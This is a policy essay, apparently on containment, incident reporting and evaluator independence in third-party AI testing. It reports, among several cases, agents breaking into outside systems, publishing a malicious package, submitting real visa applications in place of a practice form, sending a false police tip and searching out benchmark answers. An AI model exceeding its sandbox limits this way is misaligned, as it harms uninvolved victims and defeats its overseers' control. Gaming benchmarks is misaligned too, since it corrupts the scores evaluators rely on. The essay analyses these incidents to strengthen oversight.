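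A warning matters most to a lab that hasn't yet discovered the problem. Labs may not know who else uses the same evaluator, so the evaluator is often the only party that can warn all of them. But it has a reason to delay, because the warning would reveal its own mistake to every customer. A contract can reduce that temptation by requiring a warning within a set time of the first credible suspicion, for example 24 hours, with details to follow.

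Such a warning can leave out the other lab's name, the model, the score and the victim. For example, it might say that machines in a certain set of tests could reach the internet between given dates, and ask each customer to stop its runs and search its transcripts. If there are only a few major customers, the others might guess which lab found the fault, but that risk seems worth taking to prevent another break-in.

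The lab that finds the fault should also be free to warn others directly if the evaluator doesn't. Otherwise a promise to protect the evaluator's test design could stop the lab from disclosing that the network was open. Irregular itself has called for clearer ways to coordinate and share information across organisations.

### Near misses

Other organisations can learn from an open connection even if it doesn't lead to a break-in. In their voluntary practices, NIST, NSA and CISA define a *control incident* as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits set by its operator, whether or not the incident affects an outsider. A *control near-miss* is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident without becoming one.

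These definitions fit third-party testing well. The limits can be implicit, and one of the agencies' examples is an agent exploiting a misconfiguration caused by human error. The break-ins in Irregular's tests would therefore probably count as control incidents, even though Anthropic's prompt set no limits on where to look. An open connection that an engineer found and closed before the first run would probably count as a near-miss.

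The definition also covers events that don't involve hacking. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy didn't load, the model found the real State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August.

NSA (2026) made the definition of control incidents less clear when it announced the practices, because it described these incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that followed this wording might leave out cases where an agent broke its limits but had no real-world impact. That would be a mistake, because serious escapes are too rare to show which controls fail often.

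### Legal duties to report

In October, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must disclose incidents involving their models immediately. According to Hoefer, it then asked an official to design the reporting process. Existing reporting laws are mostly aimed at more serious harm. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and the EU's AI Act both apply to developers of advanced models. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act applies to companies in sectors such as energy and health care. Poireault (2026) reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* that key details of the US act's rules were still uncertain in late September.

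| Source of the duty | Status | What has to be reported | Who reports, and to whom | Near misses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint US practices | Voluntary | Control incidents, with or without harm to outsiders | Organisations that train or evaluate agents, to affected parties, the government and the public | Yes |
| White House task force | Demand announced in October 2026, with the process still to be designed | Incidents involving advanced models | Developers, to federal officials | Unclear |
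| California's act | Law since January 2026 | Mainly incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk | Developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days | No |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025 | Serious incidents, such as serious harm to health, property or critical infrastructure | Developers of the most capable models, to the EU's AI Office, without undue delay | No |
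| US critical-infrastructure act | Passed in 2022, with rules unsettled in September 2026 | Substantial cyber incidents | Companies in covered sectors, to CISA | No |

The break-ins in Irregular's tests probably didn't meet California's threshold, since no one has reported an injury. The EU's definition is broader, but it is unclear whether it covers a few hundred rows of a small company's data. So the practices that best fit these incidents are voluntary.

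The California and EU duties in the table also fall on the developer, even if an outside evaluator was running the test. If the evaluator discovers an incident and doesn't tell the lab, the lab won't know to report it. The voluntary US practices do cover evaluators, but the lab and the evaluator could each assume that the other had contacted the government. Policymakers may take a while to close this gap. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists coordination among developers, deployers and users as an area for future work but doesn't mention outside evaluators. Until then, the lab and the evaluator should name the organisation that will report incidents and require it to send the other a copy of each report.

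Companies also have a reason to say as little as possible. Hoefer points out that a candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor show what a company knew and when. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem by having NASA, which can't penalise pilots, collect their reports of close calls and remove the names. A comparable system for AI tests might get more honest reports than an agency that could also punish the company. The system would have to exclude incidents with victims, who need to know who broke into their systems.

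Most notification deadlines start when somebody discovers the incident, so a late discovery delays the notice. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. That might have met a rule requiring notice within two weeks of detection, even though the police had by then held the false tip for more than two months. An agreement between a lab and an evaluator should therefore also set a deadline for comparing the transcripts with the network logs after each batch of runs.

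## Do tighter conditions cost realism or independence?

Closed networks, handoff records and joint monitoring all restrict how an evaluator works, and several of them give a lab more control over tests of its own product. Critics fear that the results will become less realistic or less independent, and that only a few large firms will be able to meet the conditions. The loss of realism looks manageable, but the threat to independence is harder to deal with because a lab has good safety reasons to want powers it could also misuse.

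### What a closed network hides

Irregular concedes that internet access may let a model get past containment, but argues that without it, threat scenarios "lose fidelity". Evaluators then learn less from the test about what attackers could do after release. Irregular's chief executive, Lahav, has argued that testers must get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario", according to Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026).

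Irregular is right that failure in an offline test is hard to interpret. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what the model can do. But a model that fails offline may have failed only because it lacked a manual that any attacker could easily download. The lab might then release the model, believing it is harmless.

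But a success offline still counts, so an evaluator can start offline and repeat only the failures. Suppose a model solves 70 of 100 challenges offline. If that is enough for the lab to apply its strongest safeguards, online testing may be unnecessary. Otherwise the evaluator can retry the other 30 twice, once offline and once with limited internet access. If the model solves 2 of them offline and 7 online, internet access probably accounts for about 5 of the 7, and luck for the rest. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, so the size of the loss Irregular warns about is unknown.

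How much realism tighter conditions remove probably depends on the threat. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that designers start with the threat. In Irregular's malicious employee scenario, the model has to survey the company's assets, find private keys, extract data and avoid detection. Most of this happens on the company's own network, which an evaluator can simulate. A closed network would remove much more realism from a scenario in which the attacker starts outside the company and researches its staff on public websites.

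An open internet connection can't provide full realism either. Real criminals break into uninvolved companies and deceive strangers when it helps them, and no evaluator can permit a model to do that. The legitimate uses of the connection are mostly reading and downloading. Open access can also make a score less accurate, as when Kimi K3 searched GitHub for its benchmark's answers.

Offline tests are better evidence of what a model can do than of how it chooses to behave, because a model that suspects it is in a simulation may act differently. Giving the model internet access doesn't reliably solve this. Anthropic's internal research model examined the real internet and decided it was a replica.

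Irregular's argument also doesn't explain the incidents in its own tests. Irregular says the internet access was unintentional, so nobody had weighed realism against the risk.

### Between open and closed

An evaluator can choose something between a sealed network and the whole internet.

| Option | What it preserves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Closed network with local copies of tools and manuals | Most reading and downloading | The copies go out of date, or leave out something an attacker would use |
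| Simulated internet with invented sites and services | Searching, and attacks that involve outside services | It costs a lot to build, and the model may notice that it is fake |
| A short list of real sites, reached through a monitored gateway | Current information | A permitted site may contain the answers or accept data from the model |
| Open access with live monitoring | Almost everything except permission to attack outsiders | The alarm may come after the harm |

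Local copies look like the best default because a mistake in them usually only reduces accuracy somewhat. Live monitoring alone is a poor substitute. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI wants to alert its safety teams within 30 minutes when its most capable unreleased models behave worryingly. When Mythos 5 published its malicious package, 15 real systems installed it in about an hour, so an alert after half an hour could have come too late for some of them.

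Technology companies have isolated their sandboxes for a generation, and deliberately connecting them to the internet would be a major change. Some participants in the August debate thought this change had already happened. Federico Charosky, founder of the security firm Quorum Cyber, said, "We can't put this genie back in the box", because people were testing models on the internet whether they meant to or not. That is a fair description, but it doesn't justify an evaluator adding to the problem. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro of the security company SentinelOne warned that there may be victims nobody knows about. If so, open access has done more harm than the known incidents show. Some of those victims may be people whom no agreement between a lab and an evaluator could have protected, since anyone can download and test some of these models.

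AISI used to treat open access as standard but now requires a justification for it, and OpenAI has moved its own testing offline. AISI needs realistic results as much as Irregular does, so its decision is some evidence that the loss of realism is tolerable. That evidence is limited because AISI made the decision soon after an embarrassing incident, when caution was the easier choice. AISI doesn't seem to have published how its scores changed.

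### When the lab sets the conditions

A lab that can impose security requirements, inspect an evaluator's machines and pause its access has several ways to punish unwelcome findings. It can do this quietly, for example by taking three weeks over a security review instead of three days, so that the model is on sale before the review ends. An evaluator that expects this treatment may soften its conclusions without being asked.

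Anthropic had an obvious safety reason to pause third-party hacking tests of its pre-release models in July. But the next pause might come just before an awkward result, and the public would have trouble distinguishing it from a pause made for safety.

Labs have legitimate reasons to monitor how evaluators use their models. After its own security incidents, METR wrote in August that it had scanned its evaluations and had so far found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. That is reassuring, but a lab that gives an evaluator a model without its filters can reasonably want more evidence than the evaluator's own statement.

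The lab can get proof without inspecting much, because a log of connection attempts on its own server reveals nothing about the evaluator's methods. It can also publish its conditions and apply the same ones to everybody. If the lab suspends an evaluator's access, it should also face a consequence: either delaying the release or stating in the system card that it released the model without that test. No lab seems to have promised this.

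### Who controls what evaluators publish

Conditions on publication threaten independence more directly than conditions on containment do. In METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic, for example, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the November reports. In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed information and whether METR's findings depended significantly on it.

These terms had different effects over the year. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw the unredacted report and discussed the redactions in the public version. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from what it noted, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most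 informative about how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could still share its broadest conclusions about risk and a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but some of the redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets.

Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is plausible, since competitors would value evidence about Anthropic's research methods. The change of subject may explain the heavier redactions better than growing secrecy. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and other experts would most want to see evidence like that.

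Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, similarly argues that standards can't develop if auditors' judgement is opaque. There are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might escape human control, so an auditor's verdict rests heavily on judgement. Cotra works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity.

Findings about containment need much less secrecy. A competitor would learn almost nothing from whether a test machine reached an outside server, and the result takes little judgement to interpret. A lab and an evaluator could therefore agree that neither may suppress such findings, except for details that would help an attacker or identify a victim.

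Other evaluators have published their own terms, including SecureBio, which works with Anthropic. SecureBio asks some companies to cover its costs, but it never accepts funding that depends on the results. It shows developers its reports before publication and keeps control of the analysis. Advance review helps with handoffs because the lab can point out when a score came from the wrong model version. It becomes a problem when the lab can also insist on changes to the conclusions.

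### Evaluators inside the lab

Embedded evaluators, such as METR's staff at Anthropic, have access comparable to an employee's. According to Anthropic, they can watch a model during training and talk directly to staff, so they depend less on what the lab chooses to send. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasised that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, and EconoTimes that the company can require redactions. Both are correct, and redactions still matter when the conclusion is hard to assess without the removed evidence.

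Embedding evaluators at Anthropic would not have fixed the handoff that failed in Irregular's tests, because the network belonged to Irregular and they could not have inspected it from Anthropic's office. They could have read the prompt and asked how Anthropic knew that the network was closed, which might have been enough. If Anthropic moved all such tests in-house, evaluators could see everything, but Anthropic would own the machines and logs as well as the model.

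The critics mainly object that evaluators depend on the labs they evaluate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that bank supervisors have legal powers, whereas METR is there only as long as Anthropic wants it. METR has about 35 employees, by Gyges' account, and Anthropic has thousands. Gyges also objects to the free model use that METR accepts from labs. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's funding, through the research organisation RAND, to a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits being unable to prove that anyone intended the money for METR.

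Some of this is weaker than it looks. METR can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, or donations made at their direction. METR says it has raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it could survive a quarrel with one lab. It has also criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not adequately support its conclusion. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed an early warning threshold.

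An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably not have published those findings. Yet money can't replace access, and Gyges is right that Anthropic could withdraw it. Nothing in METR's record removes that risk. A contract could at least fix a minimum term and require the lab to publish its reasons for ending the arrangement early.

Commercial evaluators have different ties to labs. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. But it is paying the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators. Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding, but neither exists yet. Accenture is probably big enough to survive losing the contract, while a small evaluator might not be, but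 Accenture also has more business with Anthropic to protect.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought their access fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September. METR's first assessment, for example, covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A reader who hears that METR is "inside OpenAI" could easily assume that someone has also examined the other runs.

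Apollo's terms also create a new handoff. Its six staff can't publish what they learn from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions in conversation that a network was open, Apollo may know about a problem that it can't report. But Apollo is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. Agreements about containment should include this protection.

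### One evaluator for four labs

Four labs used Irregular's environments, so one open connection affected them all. The arithmetic makes the case for spreading the work among more evaluators less clear than this suggests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each evaluator has a 2% chance each year of a serious fault that reaches every lab it serves, and that faults at different evaluators are independent.

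| | Each lab has its own evaluator | All four share one |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that at least one lab is affected | 7.8% | 2% |
| Chance that all four are affected | About 1 in 6 million | 2% |
| Average number of labs affected per year | 0.08 | 0.08 |

When labs share an evaluator, faults happen less often, but each one affects more labs. A shared evaluator can also do more checking and warn every customer at once. The main disadvantage is that a fault leaves all four labs without a reliable test at the same time, possibly just before a release, and no unaffected evaluator is ready to take over. Each lab should therefore keep a second evaluator qualified, preferably one that builds its own environments.

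Strict conditions could make it harder for new evaluators to enter the field. If meeting them costs 600,000 a year, an evaluator that runs 60 rounds of testing pays 10,000 per round, while a newcomer that runs six pays 100,000. Labs could lower this barrier by lending evaluators environments they have already tested. Free tools also help a little, such as UK AISI's Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the transcript. The conditions should also apply only where the danger justifies them. For example, a test of whether a model gives accurate medical advice doesn't need a hardened network.

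Lack of time is a weaker excuse than cost for skipping a rehearsal. A script can run the rehearsal without the new model, so the evaluator can finish it before the model arrives, and the connection attempts are quick. If a 32-hour rehearsal had to wait for the model, it would take up 44% to 67% of a 48-to-72-hour turnaround. Irregular believes that better use of existing safeguards could prevent most incidents of this kind, though perhaps not once models become stronger.

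Reviewing the runs is the step that doesn't fit the lab's schedule. A round includes thousands of runs, and some can last more than a day, so the lab will usually want its score before anyone has compared the transcripts with the network logs. The lab could treat the score as provisional until then, which would make little difference unless the comparison found a problem.

### Inspection by a third body

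An inspector who works for neither side could ease several of these problems. The evaluator would undergo one inspection instead of four, and it wouldn't have to open its systems to the companies it judges. Cotra's doubts about auditing apply less here, because an inspector can already test whether a network is closed.

The lab would also have to rely on the inspector. A certificate issued in March doesn't show that the network is closed in July, but a busy lab might assume it does. The regulator in the ValuJet case was also supposed to monitor the maintenance contractor's certificate, and did so inadequately. Inspections would work best if they were unannounced and checked that the evaluator tests its network before every run, and if the lab still asked for the results.

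It isn't obvious who should do this. AISI has the expertise, but it runs similar tests, had an incident of its own and helps fund METR. A body with legal powers would answer Gyges' objection about revocable access, but no existing voluntary practice creates one.

### The Accord's auditors

AI labs may bring in more outsiders anyway, since Anthropic and other AI companies pledged in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. In September, no standards existed even for what embedded evaluators should see, so auditors may also start work before anyone has settled what they should examine.

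The pledge allows either auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible. If a company can use the same organisation for both jobs, it may have no independent auditor for the tests.

A separate auditor brings a different risk. Because it would work for the lab, it could read the lab's prompts and contracts, but it might have no right to inspect an outside evaluator's network. The lab could then assume the audit covers containment, while the auditor relies on the evaluator's assurance and the evaluator expects the auditor to raise any problem. To prevent this, the lab's contracts with both should state whether the audit includes tests run on other organisations' machines, give the auditor access to evidence that those networks were closed, and require whoever finds a fault to tell the other two immediately.
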